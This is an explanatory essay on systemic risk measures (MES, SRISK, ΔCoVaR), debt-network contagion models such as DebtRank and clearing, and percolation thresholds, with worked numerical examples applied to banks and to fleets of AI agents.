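Acharya, Pedersen, Philippon and Richardson proposed marginal expected shortfall in 2010. It is a member's average loss when the system is doing badly:

MESᵢ = E[Xᵢ | S is in its worst 5%].

The simplest way to estimate MES is to average the firm's losses over the worst 5% of market days. If wᵢ is firm i's share of the system's market value, the system's ES is the sum of wᵢ × MESᵢ, so MES divides the system's ES among the firms, which ΔCoVaR does not. In fleets A and B from the first section, where all the agents are alike, each agent's MES is the fleet's ES divided by 100.

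A bank with a high MES may still have enough capital to survive. SRISK, which Brownlees and Engle developed along with Acharya, Engle and Richardson, therefore estimates how much capital a bank would lack in a crisis. Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2011), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, give the formula as

SRISK = max[0, kD − (1 − k)(1 − L)W].

D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its equity, and k is the fraction of its assets that it must cover with equity. L is the fraction of its equity that it would lose if the market fell by more than 40% in six months. Such falls are too rare to average over, so analysts usually extrapolate from days when the market falls by more than 2%. If the bank loses an average fraction m of its equity on those days, they set L to about 1 − exp(−18m). For example, an average loss of 3.85% gives an L of 50%.

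Suppose a bank has debt of 90, equity of 10, a required ratio of 8% and an L of 50%. Before the crisis it has assets of 100 and needs equity of 8, so it has 2 to spare. In the crisis it loses half its equity, which leaves it with equity of 5 and assets of 95. It now needs equity of 7.6, so its SRISK is 2.6. Any loss above about 22% of its equity would leave this bank with a shortfall.

The direction of conditioning matters because a member can be vulnerable without endangering the system. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm whose returns depend mostly on luck with its own investments. A financial crisis would probably hurt the firm, but a bad year at the firm is weak evidence about the state of the financial system. Its ΔCoVaR is therefore low, while its "exposure ΔCoVaR", which reverses the condition, is high.

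| Measure | Condition | What it estimates | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | The member is in distress | Rise in the system's VaR | Share prices |
| Exposure ΔCoVaR | The system is in distress | Rise in the member's VaR | Share prices |
| MES | The system is in its worst 5% of days | The member's average loss | Share prices |
| SRISK | The market falls by over 40% in six months | The member's missing capital | Share prices, debt, required capital ratio |

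### The same figure from different causes

The word "from" in the headings above describes only the order of the calculation. A ΔCoVaR of 2.3% does not mean that the member would cause anyone a 2.3% loss. The normal example shows why. Suppose the member's loss, X, has a standard deviation of 4%, and the loss of the rest of the system, S, has a standard deviation of 2%. Each row below describes a different world, and "noise" means an independent disturbance sized to give those standard deviations.

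| What happens | Equations | ΔCoVaR | System's 99% VaR if the member had no trouble of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's losses spread to the system | S = 0.25X + noise | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| A common shock F hits both | X = 2F + noise, S = F + noise | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| The system's losses spread to the member | X = S + noise | 2.3% | 4.7% |

In the second row, F has a standard deviation of 1.41%. In all three worlds, the correlation is 0.5 and the system's VaR starts at 4.7%, but repairing the member reduces the system's risk only in the first. The two losses have the same joint distribution in all three, so no statistic calculated from the pairs of weekly losses could distinguish the worlds, however long the record.

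Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge that ΔCoVaR captures dependence between extreme losses "in a non-causal sense", and they partly defend this as an advantage. If many small funds hold the same assets and borrow in the same way, the failure of one would not bring down the system. But if it fails because of those assets, the others are probably failing too. Adrian and Brunnermeier call such funds "systemic as a herd" and want each fund's ΔCoVaR to reflect that.

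This is a good defence if the goal is to estimate how bad things are likely to be when a particular member is in trouble, but it doesn't help someone decide which member to repair. Adrian and Brunnermeier themselves say that regulators should not explicitly target ΔCoVaR or use it to guide taxes on systemic risk.

### How well the measures have predicted

Risk often builds up in calm years, when prices barely move, so a measure based on current prices tends to show the least risk just before a crisis. For example, average ΔCoVaR among the largest US firms was low during the credit boom of 2003–2006. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore forecast a firm's later ΔCoVaR from its size, its leverage, how much it relied on short-term debt to finance long-term assets, how long its shares had been unusually expensive, and market conditions.

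Their forecast made at the end of 2006 explained more than a third of the differences between firms in ΔCoVaR during the crisis of 2007–2009. An equivalent forecast based on VaR explained none of them. For the end of 2008, a forecast made a year ahead explained about a fifth of the differences, while one made three months ahead explained more than three quarters.

These results are impressive for a crisis that surprised most people, but the forecast was of ΔCoVaR itself, not of when the crisis would come or how much damage each firm would do to the others. Benoit and colleagues point out that nobody can measure a firm's contribution to systemic risk, even afterwards, so the forecasts cannot be checked against it.

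A narrower test checks whether actual losses are statistically consistent with the forecasts. *Backtesting Marginal Expected Shortfall and Related Systemic Risk Measures*, by Banulescu-Radu, Hurlin and Leymarie, reports such tests on US financial firms, in which a standard model gave valid forecasts of MES and SRISK over a medium-term horizon. This finding is compatible with the critical comparison by Benoit and colleagues, which Hurlin co-wrote, because a forecast of a bank's losses in a bad market can be accurate even if those losses are a poor measure of the harm the bank does.

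### How precise they are

All of these measures depend on estimates of extreme losses, and those estimates vary a lot with the method. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2011), in *Model Risk of Systemic Risk Models*, calculated the VaR of large US financial firms in 18 ways, using six common methods and three lengths of history. For the four banks they present in detail, the highest estimate was typically three times the lowest. For one of these banks, it was more than 13 times the lowest during the turmoil of 2008.

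MES can be even less stable when few days count as a crisis. In one case, Danielsson and colleagues used 500 days of prices to estimate the 1% MES of a $1,000 holding in Bank of New York Mellon. One method gave $18.02 and another gave $0.35, although they nearly agreed on the expected shortfall of the whole market. The second method counted only one day as a market crisis, and the bank's shares hardly moved that day. At the usual 5% level, the highest estimate during the crisis was mostly about twice the lowest.

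To test ΔCoVaR on four banks, researchers reshuffled the errors in the regression 1,000 times and re-estimated it each time. The banks' 99% confidence intervals overlapped too much to tell with confidence whether State Street was riskier for the system than JP Morgan. Even these intervals assume the regression has the right form.

Adrian and Brunnermeier accept that tail estimates are imprecise, which is one reason they forecast ΔCoVaR from balance-sheet figures that are easier to measure. For a few firms with prices going back to 1926, they also compared estimates from the longer and shorter records and found a correlation of 96%. This eases concern about the length of the record, but it doesn't narrow the intervals for comparing one bank with another.

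Danielsson and colleagues also object to the choice of events. A daily loss at the 99th percentile happens two or three times a year, while extreme market turmoil happens perhaps once a decade. Using these losses to learn about extreme turmoil assumes that banks depend on each other in the same way in both. They would require any measure used for policy to come with confidence intervals and a record of performance in past turmoil, to signal turmoil before it starts, and to concern events about as rare as real crises.

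### What they add to simpler figures

A simpler measure, beta, might give much of the same information as MES. Beta, a standard figure in finance, is the average percentage by which a share moves when the market moves by 1%. Benoit and colleagues show that, if correlation captures all the dependence between a firm and the market, MES equals the firm's beta multiplied by the market's expected shortfall. The market's expected shortfall is the same for every firm, so ranking firms by MES then gives the same order as ranking them by beta.

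Real data come close to this result. Among 94 large US financial firms between 2000 and 2010, the ten with the highest MES and the ten with the highest beta, a measure of systematic rather than systemic risk, overlapped by 85% on average.

SRISK mostly tracks debt. In the later part of the sample (2008 to 2010), liabilities alone explained 83% of the differences in SRISK between firms. For example, suppose two banks each have equity of 10 and a required capital ratio of 8%. The first owes 45 and would lose 70% of its equity in a crisis, while the second owes 120 and would lose 30%. Their SRISKs are 0.84 and 3.16, so the second bank scores much higher even though it would lose much less of its equity. That ranking may be correct, because the second bank would be shorter of capital, but a regulator could have learned most of this from the balance sheet.

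ΔCoVaR adds hardly any information beyond VaR about how a single bank's risk changes from month to month. In the regression described above, a bank's slope b is fixed and its median loss is close to zero, so its ΔCoVaR is almost a constant multiple of its VaR. Danielsson and colleagues found that the correlation between the two over time was mostly above 99%.

Between banks, however, VaR and ΔCoVaR are only weakly linked, and two banks with the same VaR can have very different ΔCoVaRs. This was Adrian and Brunnermeier's main point, and both groups of critics confirm it. ΔCoVaR adds most in comparisons between banks, but those are also the comparisons where the confidence intervals overlap.

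The measures also rank firms differently. On 45.7% of the days that Benoit and colleagues studied, none of the 94 firms was in the top ten by all three measures. The top tens by MES and ΔCoVaR overlapped by 43% on average, and those by SRISK and ΔCoVaR by 9.9%. Part of this difference is legitimate, because a bank that would suffer in a crisis would not necessarily cause one. But a regulator then has to decide which kind of bank it wants to identify before choosing a measure, and cannot use agreement between measures as a check.

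The European Central Bank occasional paper *How useful is market information for the identification of G-SIBs?* (Busch, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2021) compares ΔCoVaR with the official method for identifying the world's most systemically important banks. The official score combines balance-sheet data on size, complexity, connections to other institutions, cross-border business and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. The paper uses ΔCoVaR because, like the official score, it concerns how a bank's distress affects others.

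The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. It rose to 0.30 without three huge Chinese banks, whose shares had tended to move in the opposite direction from world markets in bad times. Taken literally, their ΔCoVaR implied that their failure would benefit the world economy. Among the remaining banks, selection by ΔCoVaR would have matched the official choices 58% of the time between 2014 and 2018.

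ΔCoVaR scores were also unstable, with a year-to-year correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.99 for the official scores. Using all past prices instead of the latest three years raised the correlation to 0.96 but made the scores slower to react to new information. Busch and colleagues conclude that ΔCoVaR is unsuitable for ranking banks by itself, though the official score is also an imperfect benchmark, because it is based on expert judgement and weights its five categories equally.

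One proposal is to use ΔCoVaR to choose better weights, which would give cross-border business 43% and size 27%, instead of 20% each. This is a sensible compromise in principle, but the balance-sheet figures explained only about 15% of the variation in ΔCoVaR, which is a weak basis for setting weights.

### When more danger lowers the score

Löffler and Raupach (2015), in *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, set estimation problems aside by assuming that the true distributions were known. They changed one feature of a bank at a time and checked whether the system's risk and the bank's own score moved in the same direction.

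For ΔCoVaR they often did not. The normal formula depends on the correlation between the bank and the system, and a bank can reduce this correlation by taking more risks of its own. In the common-shock row of the table above, doubling the noise in X lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.32 and ΔCoVaR from 2.3% to 1.5%. In Löffler and Raupach's model of 50 equal banks, when a bank with half the usual exposure to the common factor raised its own volatility from 15% to 25% a year, its ΔCoVaR fell by 30%, even though the system became slightly riskier because the bank is part of it.

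They then added contagion by making one of the 50 banks infectious. Whenever that bank's own shock was among the worst 5%, some fraction of the shock also hit every other bank. As they raised the fraction from zero, the system became more dangerous, but the infectious bank's ΔCoVaR stayed flat until the fraction reached about 0.75, then began to rise. Its exposure ΔCoVaR and its beta fell over part of the range.

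The surprising flat stretch follows from the definition of ΔCoVaR, which measures the system's worst outcomes when the infectious bank's total loss is fixed at a bad level. The bank can reach that loss through its own shock or through the common factor. Unless contagion is very strong, the system does worst when the common factor is terrible and the bank's own shock is good enough to offset part of it. In those cases the bank infects nobody, so the strength of contagion doesn't affect ΔCoVaR.

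The infected banks got higher scores. At a fraction of 0.75, ΔCoVaR was 2.1% for the infectious bank and 2.8% for each bank it infected. ΔCoVaR ranked the infectious bank lower in all ten variations of the model that Löffler and Raupach tried, including larger infectious banks, several infectious banks and delayed spread. Replacing VaR with expected shortfall did not fix the problem. If regulators charged banks according to ΔCoVaR, a bank could become more infectious without increasing its own charge, and its competitors' charges would rise.

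Busch and colleagues reply that no regulator would use ΔCoVaR alone. A bank that took more risks would face higher capital requirements under other rules, and one that grew would get a higher official score for size. They also doubt that banks would deliberately make their own share prices more volatile. These replies are reasonable about the incentives of large banks, but they do not explain the reversed ranking in the contagion model. They also apply poorly to AI agents, because an operator may be able to make an agent more erratic by changing a single setting.

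### Agents without a share price

AI agents have no traded price, which is the main input to all of these measures. A bank's share price reflects, in money, the future losses investors expect from any cause. It provides new data every trading day, even if the bank goes decades without failing. An agent's logs contain only the problems that have already happened and that someone noticed.

Banking has the same problem on a smaller scale. Busch and colleagues had to leave out 12 large banks, including Rabobank and Crédit Mutuel, for lack of market data. Regulators can still calculate the official score for those banks from their published accounts. But SRISK would need an agent's debt, equity and required capital ratio, none of which exist.

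The share price of the company that develops or runs an agent would be a poor measure of the harm the agent causes. The price also depends on everything else the company does, and it reflects losses to shareholders, which may be small even when the agent does great harm to other people. Insurance premiums would be a better measure if insurers sold cover for individual agents, although a premium would reflect only the harms named in the policy.

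An operator could instead record each agent's losses or error rate every day and calculate its MES, which is its average loss on the fleet's worst days. But tail measures like this need a lot of data. A 99% CoVaR given a 99% event concerns the worst 1% of outcomes within 1% of cases, or one observation in 10,000. With one observation per working day, that is one every 40 years. For banks, quantile regression reduces this problem by fitting a line to data from ordinary weeks too, since prices also move then. An agent that loses nothing on most days doesn't provide that variation, and if its operator replaces the underlying model every six months, it has only 26 weeks of history before its behaviour may change. Counting every task as an observation would give a busy fleet more usable data, as long as the tasks are not all exposed to the same fault at the same time.

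The fleets from the first section show how ΔCoVaR behaves when failures are all or nothing. At the 99% level, it is 0 for every agent in every fleet. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 99% VaR of 0, which is also its median, so its "distress" is the same as its normal state. At the 99.5% level, an agent's VaR is 1, and ΔCoVaR usefully distinguishes fleet A from fleet B. It is 1 unit for each agent in fleet A, where failures are independent, and 100 units for each agent in fleet B, where all the agents fail together.

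But in the fleet where a dispatcher's failure stops the 99 agents that depend on it, ΔCoVaR is also 100 units for every agent, so it doesn't distinguish the dispatcher from the agents that stop with it. Identifying the dispatcher requires a record of which agents depend on which others.

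## Contagion through a network of debts

For banks, a record of who depends on whom exists in principle, because every loan has a lender, a borrower and an amount. Network models use these loans to calculate how one bank's loss spreads to the others. The results differ greatly depending on whether lenders take losses only when a borrower fails to pay, or as soon as the borrower's finances weaken.

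### Clearing the debts

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out what each bank pays when all debts fall due together. A bank that has enough money pays everything it owes. A bank that doesn't pays out all it has, and its creditors share the money in proportion to their claims. The difficulty is that a bank's money includes payments from other banks, which may in turn depend on what the first bank pays. Each bank's total payment pᵢ therefore has to satisfy

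pᵢ = min(dᵢ, cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ).

Here dᵢ is the total bank i owes, cᵢ is the value of its assets outside the network, and aⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debt owed to bank i. The solution is a fixed point, which means that putting the list of payments into the right-hand side for every bank gives the same list back.

Suppose bank A owes 20 to bank B, B owes 20 to C, and C owes 20 to A. Each bank also has outside assets of 22 and owes 20 to its depositors, who rank equally with the other banks. Each bank's equity (what it owns minus what it owes) is therefore 2. Then A loses 21 of its outside assets.

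If C paid in full, A would have 1 + 20 = 21 and would pay that out, half of it to B. B would then have 32.5 and C would have 38.25. But now C cannot pay in full either, so A has only 20.125, and the calculation goes round again with smaller and smaller changes. Since all three banks are paying out everything they have, we can drop the "min" and solve three ordinary equations:

p_A = 1 + p_C/2, p_B = 22 + p_A/2, p_C = 22 + p_B/2.

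| Bank | Owes | Pays | Loss to the bank it owes | Loss to its depositors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 40 | 38 | 1 | 1 |

The depositors lose 15 and the banks' owners lose 6, which adds up to the original 21, so clearing redistributes the loss without adding to it. If the banks had never lent to each other, only A would have failed, but its depositors would have lost 19. The network therefore caused two more failures but reduced depositors' losses by 4. Whether it made things worse depends on the aggregation function.

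Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists, and that it is unique under mild conditions. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems: Properties of Equilibria* (Stachurski, 2022) shows that the solution is unique even without those conditions, as long as at least one firm in the network has cash. If none does, there can be more than one solution. For example, if two banks owe each other 10 and own nothing else, both paying 10 is a solution, and so is both paying nothing.

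### Losses that pass on before a default

In the clearing model, a bank that loses 90% of its equity passes no losses to its creditors, because it can still pay its debts. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) reports that researchers who apply default-only models to real banking systems typically find little contagion. This is puzzling, because regulators worry a lot whenever a large bank is in trouble.

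One explanation is that a loan loses value well before the borrower defaults. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016) gives the example of the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed pools of assets that included risky mortgages. Losses on many of these pools never reached the level at which AIG had to pay out. But as the assets got worse, the banks that held the guarantees demanded collateral, and those demands brought AIG down in 2008.

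Battiston and collaborators proposed DebtRank in 2012 to capture losses of this kind. It assumes that if a borrower loses, for example, 10% of its equity, its lenders reduce the value of their loans to it by 10%. In the original version, each bank passes on losses only once. In *DebtRank* (2015), Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues derived the rule's effects from banks' accounts and allowed banks to pass on losses more than once.

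The derivation is short. A bank's debts stay the same when its loans lose value, so each unit lost on a loan reduces its equity by one unit. Suppose bank i has lent Aᵢⱼ to bank j and has initial equity Eᵢ. If j loses 10% of its equity, i loses 0.1 × Aᵢⱼ, which is 0.1 × Aᵢⱼ/Eᵢ as a fraction of its own equity. The ratios Λᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ/Eᵢ make up the leverage matrix. If hᵢ(t) is the fraction of its equity that bank i has lost by step t, then

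hᵢ(t+1) = min[1, hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ (hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(t−1))].

At each step, banks pass on only their new losses, since passing on the running total would count old losses again. Once a bank has failed, its lenders have written off their loans to it completely, and it drops out of the matrix.

Suppose two banks have lent to each other. Bank 1's loan to bank 2 equals 0.8 of bank 1's equity, and bank 2's loan to bank 1 equals 0.9 of bank 2's equity. If bank 1 loses 10% of its equity, bank 2 loses 9%, then bank 1 loses another 7.2%, then bank 2 another 6.5%, and so on. Each round trip multiplies the loss by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In total, bank 1 loses 10/(1 − 0.72), or about 36%, and bank 2 loses 9/(1 − 0.72), or about 32%. The original DebtRank would stop at 17.2% for bank 1 and 9% for bank 2.

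The largest eigenvalue of this leverage matrix (its spectral radius) is the square root of 0.72, or about 0.85, so shocks fade. Bardoscia and colleagues show that, if no bank fails, the final losses are h = (I − Λ)⁻¹h(1), where h(1) lists the losses from the initial shock and I is the identity matrix. If the largest eigenvalue is above 1, losses grow until at least one bank fails, however small the shock.

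Raising the 0.9 to 1.3 increases the eigenvalue to about 1.02. After the same 10% loss at bank 1, bank 2 fails at its seventh round of losses. Bank 1 writes off its whole loan and loses 90% of its equity in total. With an initial loss of only 0.1% at bank 1, bank 2 still fails, but at its 89th round, which leaves much more time to intervene. Bank 1 then loses 80.1% of its equity, almost as much as after a shock 100 times larger.

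A loss of 0.1% is unlikely to destroy a real bank. The result comes from DebtRank's rule that lenders write down loans in exact proportion to the borrower's losses. A bank that has lost 10% of its equity will probably still repay nearly everything, so a 10% write-down is too pessimistic, while the clearing model's write-down of zero is too optimistic. Caccioli describes later versions of DebtRank in which small losses hardly spread. An eigenvalue above 1 is therefore best read as a warning about what would happen if lenders reacted as strongly as DebtRank assumes.

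### A test on 183 European banks

Bardoscia and colleagues applied their model to 183 listed European banks, using accounts from 2008 to 2013. The accounts gave each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, but not who had lent to whom, so the researchers generated 100 plausible networks for each experiment.

The initial shock was a 0.5% fall in the value of every bank's outside assets. Contagion multiplied the direct loss of equity by about three in normal periods and by about six during the crisis. The losses were 1.3 to 1.7 times those from the original DebtRank. The system also became safer between 2008 and 2013. In 2008, a 0.5% shock was enough to bring losses close to their maximum, while in 2013 it took a shock about five times as large.

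A 0.5% shock to a bank's assets removes a much larger share of its equity, because banks hold many assets for each unit of equity. In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013), the average ratio of outside assets to equity among the 50 largest European banks was about 25. At a bank with that ratio, the shock directly removes about 12.5% of equity, so the amplification factor cannot exceed 8, and a factor of six means losing about 75% of equity. This limit also makes the factor fall as the shock grows, so amplification factors are only comparable for shocks of the same size.

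The researchers then shocked one bank at a time. They measured a bank's impact by how much equity the whole system lost when that bank was shocked, and its vulnerability by how much equity it lost on average across all the experiments. The banks with the largest impact were also the most vulnerable, which raises the risk that trouble at other banks will spread to those that could do the most harm. This pattern may partly reflect how the researchers generated the networks, since their method gives the most links to banks that lend and borrow a lot.

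### Whether more connections help

A bank with many borrowers loses little if one of them fails, but more borrowers' failures can harm it. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that either effect can be larger, depending on the size of the shock.

In the basic model, n identical banks owe each other large amounts, and each also has debts to outsiders, such as depositors and employees, who get paid first. In normal times, each bank earns a surplus over what it owes the outsiders. The critical shock size is n times this surplus, which is all the spare money in the system.

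Suppose ten banks each have a surplus of 1, so the critical size is 10. The table shows what happens when one bank suffers a loss of 8.5 or 12. A bank fails if it cannot pay all its debts.

| Network | Failures after a loss of 8.5 | Outsiders' loss | Failures after a loss of 12 | Outsiders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (every bank owes every other equally) | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Ring (each bank owes only the next) | 8 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
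| Two separate complete groups of five | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 |

After the smaller loss, the bank that was hit is short by 7.5. In the complete network, its nine creditors lose about 0.83 each, which their surplus covers. In the ring, the next bank loses the whole 7.5 and has a surplus of only 1, so it is short by 6.5. The shortage shrinks by 1 at each bank and runs out after eight failures. After a loss of 12, however, the complete network does no better than the ring. Separate groups do best in that case, because they limit how many banks the loss can reach and make the first bank's outside creditors bear more of it.

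Acemoglu and colleagues judge networks mainly by the number of failures, because each failure in their model destroys a project that would have paid off later. An authority that cared only about depositors would rank the networks differently. Separating the groups saves five banks from the larger loss, but outsiders lose 5 more units.

The critical shock size also falls when several banks are hit at once. With two shocks, it is 5 for each rather than 10, so a common shock can be large enough that a dense network's connections no longer help.

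In *Mapping Systemic Risk*, Smerlak, Stoll and colleagues (2015) model a bank that loses its entire outside investment. With equity at 3% of assets and half of all assets liquid, its creditors survive only if each bank has at least 11 creditors. Fewer are needed if banks hold more equity or more liquid assets. For most realistic settings, the failures hardly spread beyond the direct creditors.

Acemoglu and colleagues also question the use of eigenvectors to find the most dangerous banks. Such methods suit systems where effects grow in proportion to their causes, as in DebtRank, but a default is a sudden change. For large shocks, they propose a "harmonic distance", the average number of steps it takes to get from one bank to another by repeatedly moving from a lender to one of its borrowers, chosen with probability proportional to the size of its loan. Banks within a certain harmonic distance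 of the failed bank fail too. Even when the network is fully known, the right way to rank banks therefore depends on how losses pass between them.

### How much contagion adds

Glasserman and Young are more sceptical of pure default contagion. They assume a probability distribution of shocks rather than choosing one, and ask whether a group of banks is more likely to fail through contagion or through its own direct losses.

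In one of their examples, a central bank owes 10 to each of four smaller banks. Contagion brings down all four only if the central bank loses more than 80, but all five banks also fail if the central bank directly loses more than 10 and each small bank more than 5. If the banks' losses are independent and each is equally likely to be any fraction of the bank's outside assets, the probability is about 47% for failure through contagion and about 61% for failure through direct losses. Both probabilities are far too high for real banks, but the comparison matters more than the levels. If banks tend to suffer losses at the same time, joint direct failure becomes even more likely.

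The result uses each bank's size, its ratio of outside assets to equity, and the fraction of its debt that it owes to other financial institutions, so it can be applied without knowing the network. In the European data, a typical bank could not bring down a group of banks whose combined equity was more than 3.2 times its own.

Glasserman and Young also calculate an upper limit on how much lending between banks can add to the expected loss. If every bank has at most a 1% chance of direct default and owes at most 43% of its debt to other banks, this lending raises the expected loss by at most 1.75%. Even if every dollar of unpaid debt creates another 50 cents of bankruptcy costs, the limit is only 4.2%. These limits hold for any arrangement of the loans and allow for shocks that hit several banks at once, but they don't cover distributions in which enormous losses are relatively common.

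This is a strong result about average losses, but systemic risk is mostly about rare ones. Suppose a network adds 1.75% to the expected loss, all of it in a crisis with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The network would then increase the loss in that crisis by 17.5 times the overall expected loss. The limit is therefore compatible with the amplification factors in the European study, which describe what happens after a shock has hit every bank. That study also allows banks to pass on losses before they default, and it measures losses against equity, which is much smaller than total assets.

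The two camps also disagree about which creditors are paid first. Acemoglu and colleagues object that Glasserman and Young leave out outside creditors who are paid before banks, and that this omission limits how large a shock can be and therefore how far it spreads. Glasserman and Young reply that ranking creditors by type is questionable because banks, firms and individuals all hold bank debt and deposits.

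The order of repayment makes a large difference in the three-bank example. When depositors ranked equally with banks, A paid B 10 of the 20 it owed, B paid C 16, and C paid A 19. If depositors are paid first, A pays B nothing, B pays C 2, and C pays A 4. Depositors still lose 15 in total, but A's depositors bear all of it. The banks, debts and initial loss are the same in both cases, so anyone applying either theory to a real system must first check the contracts for the order of repayment.

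Glasserman and Young expect contagion to do much more harm through falling confidence in borrowers than through actual defaults. They cite the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards and attributed about two-thirds of the losses from borrowers' and trading partners' credit problems in the crisis to falling values and only a third to defaults. Contagion through loans can also combine with forced sales of assets that many banks hold. Caccioli describes a study of Austrian banks in which either channel alone did little damage, but the two together could make the system unstable.

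### Networks known only from totals

Researchers often have to estimate loans they cannot observe. Bardoscia and colleagues first drew links at random, making a loan more likely when the lender lent a lot in total and the borrower borrowed a lot. They chose the settings so that about 5% of possible links existed. They then assigned amounts with a procedure called RAS, which scales each lender's loans to match its known total, then each borrower's debts to match its total, and repeats the two steps until both sets of totals match.

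A network can match every bank's total lending and borrowing and still be wrong. In all three ten-bank networks in the table above, every bank lends and borrows the same total amount, yet a loss of 8.5 causes one, eight or five failures. Because the totals don't determine the network, the estimated number of failures depends heavily on the researcher's assumption about how many links exist.

DebtRank may be less sensitive to this problem. Poledna, Hinteregger and Thurner (2018), in *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network*, say that DebtRank's results seem fairly robust to different reconstructions. The ten-bank networks suggest one reason. If all banks have equal equity and lend equal totals, the largest eigenvalue of the leverage matrix is each bank's total interbank lending divided by its equity, however the loans are arranged. Missing data on individual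 links is then less of a problem, but this helps only if losses really do pass on in proportion.

Errors in the amounts can still matter a lot when the eigenvalue is close to 1, which is when a regulator most needs the measure to be reliable. In the two-bank case, suppose bank 2's true leverage entry is 1.1. A 10% loss at bank 1 then grows to 83%, and bank 2 loses 92%. If an analyst underestimates the entry by 10%, the predicted losses are only about 48% at each bank. If the analyst overestimates it by 10%, the model predicts that bank 2 fails. With a true entry of 0.5, the same errors would change bank 1's predicted loss only from 16.7% to 15.6% or 17.9%.

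Leaving out whole members can be even worse. Poledna and colleagues combined data on loans between Austrian banks in 2008 with data on companies' loans and deposits, and calculated DebtRank for 796 banks and the 5,000 companies with the most debt. The network of banks alone contained only 29% of the systemic risk. The eighth most important member was a company whose default would have affected up to 39% of the financial system, and some companies with assets of less than €1 billion scored about as high. The researchers had to estimate some loan amounts and had only one year of data, but those estimates alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

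Missing information can also make a crisis worse. Glasserman and Young recount that before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, nobody could tell who would be owed how much, or when. Lenders who don't know which banks are exposed may stop lending to all of them, including the safe ones.

### What absorbs the losses

Both kinds of model depend on equity. In the clearing model, it is how much a bank can lose before it passes any loss on. In DebtRank, it is the denominator of every entry in the leverage matrix. Equity suits both roles because it is in the same unit as the losses, it appears in published accounts, and losses use it up, so a bank with equity of 8 survives one loss of 5 but not a second.

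An AI agent has no obvious counterpart to equity. A check on incoming messages can protect it, but errors don't use up the check the way losses use up equity. A check that catches 90% of errors may catch 90% of the next thousand too, or may miss the same kind of error every time. Hours of human review do run out, so they are a closer match, but they aren't measured in the same unit as the harm they prevent. The equity of the company that runs the agent can pay for damage, but it doesn't stop the agent from passing a mistake to another agent.

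Agents have no equity, so researchers cannot calculate a leverage matrix for them from financial accounts. They would have to measure each entry directly, for example by putting errors into one agent's work and counting how many appear in another's. The result could change with the task, the instructions or the underlying model.

Errors also spread differently from unpaid debts. When a bank is short by 7.5, nine creditors can share the loss, which is why the complete network could absorb it. If an agent sends a wrong message to nine others, each receives the whole error, so adding connections does not dilute it. A lender's loss on a loan is also limited to the amount it lent, but an agent that acts on one wrong instruction may do any amount of damage.

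## When a small failure spreads through a network

If everyone who receives a wrong message gets the whole error, the number of members it reaches matters most. Network scientists have studied this kind of spread in diseases, computer viruses, power cuts and fads. They often find a threshold that separates systems where failures almost always stay small from systems where a single failure can reach a large part of the network. The threshold depends on how failures pass between members, and two reasonable assumptions about this can lead to opposite conclusions about whether to add links.

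### How far an outbreak gets

The simplest model is percolation. Links connect random pairs of agents in a very large fleet, and a failed agent passes its failure along each link independently with the same probability. If we delete the links that would not transmit a failure, an outbreak consists of all the agents still connected to the first one that failed.

The reproduction number, β, is the average number of further failures that one failure causes while failures are still rare. If agents have five links on average and each link has a 30% chance of transmitting a failure, β is 1.5.

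Let S be the share of the fleet that a large outbreak reaches. An agent has, on average, βS transmitting links to agents in the outbreak. In a large random network the number of such links follows a Poisson distribution, so an agent has none with probability exp(−βS). The agents with none are the ones that escape, so 1 − S = exp(−βS), or

S = 1 − exp(−βS).

S = 0 is always a solution, and a positive solution exists only if β is above 1. At β = 1.5 the positive solution is 0.583, so a large outbreak reaches about 58% of the fleet. The share is about 18% at β = 1.1 and 80% at β = 2. When β is below 1, the average outbreak reaches 1/(1 − β) agents, regardless of fleet size. That is 2 agents at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.9.

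Many failures stay small even above the threshold. The first agent to fail belongs to the large connected group with probability S, which is about 58% at β = 1.5, so about 42% of failures start outside the group and stay small. The rest reach about 58% of the fleet, so the average failure reaches about 34% of it.

Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* made this connection between epidemics and percolation widely known. Hiraoka and Saramäki (2026) explain in *Disentangling epidemics and percolation* that the two match exactly only if transmissions are independent and equally likely on every link. Transmissions in real outbreaks are often not independent, because a member that stays infectious for longer is more likely to infect each of its neighbours.

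According to *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, a correction to Newman's work, this problem doesn't change the threshold or the size of a large outbreak, but it may change the chance of one. Suppose operators shut down half of all compromised agents before they send anything, and the other half each pass the failure to three others on average. β is still 1.5 and a large outbreak still reaches 58% of the fleet, but a single failure now starts one only 29% of the time.

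### Splitting a fleet into segments

Nagaraj and Lee apply the outbreak equation to fleets of agents. They prove (Theorem 2.7) that if an operator divides a very large fleet into m isolated segments of equal size, an outbreak that starts in one segment reaches at most S/m of the fleet. With four segments and β = 1.5, that limit is about 15%. In their simulations of 4,000 agents at β = 2, the largest outbreak reached 80% of the fleet when it was undivided, 20% with four segments and 5% with sixteen.

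The 15% cap assumes that β stays the same inside each segment, so it applies to a fleet whose agents need as many partners as before and replace the links they lose. If the operator of a randomly connected fleet cuts the links between four segments without replacing them, each agent keeps about a quarter of its links, β falls from 1.5 to 0.375, and large outbreaks become impossible.

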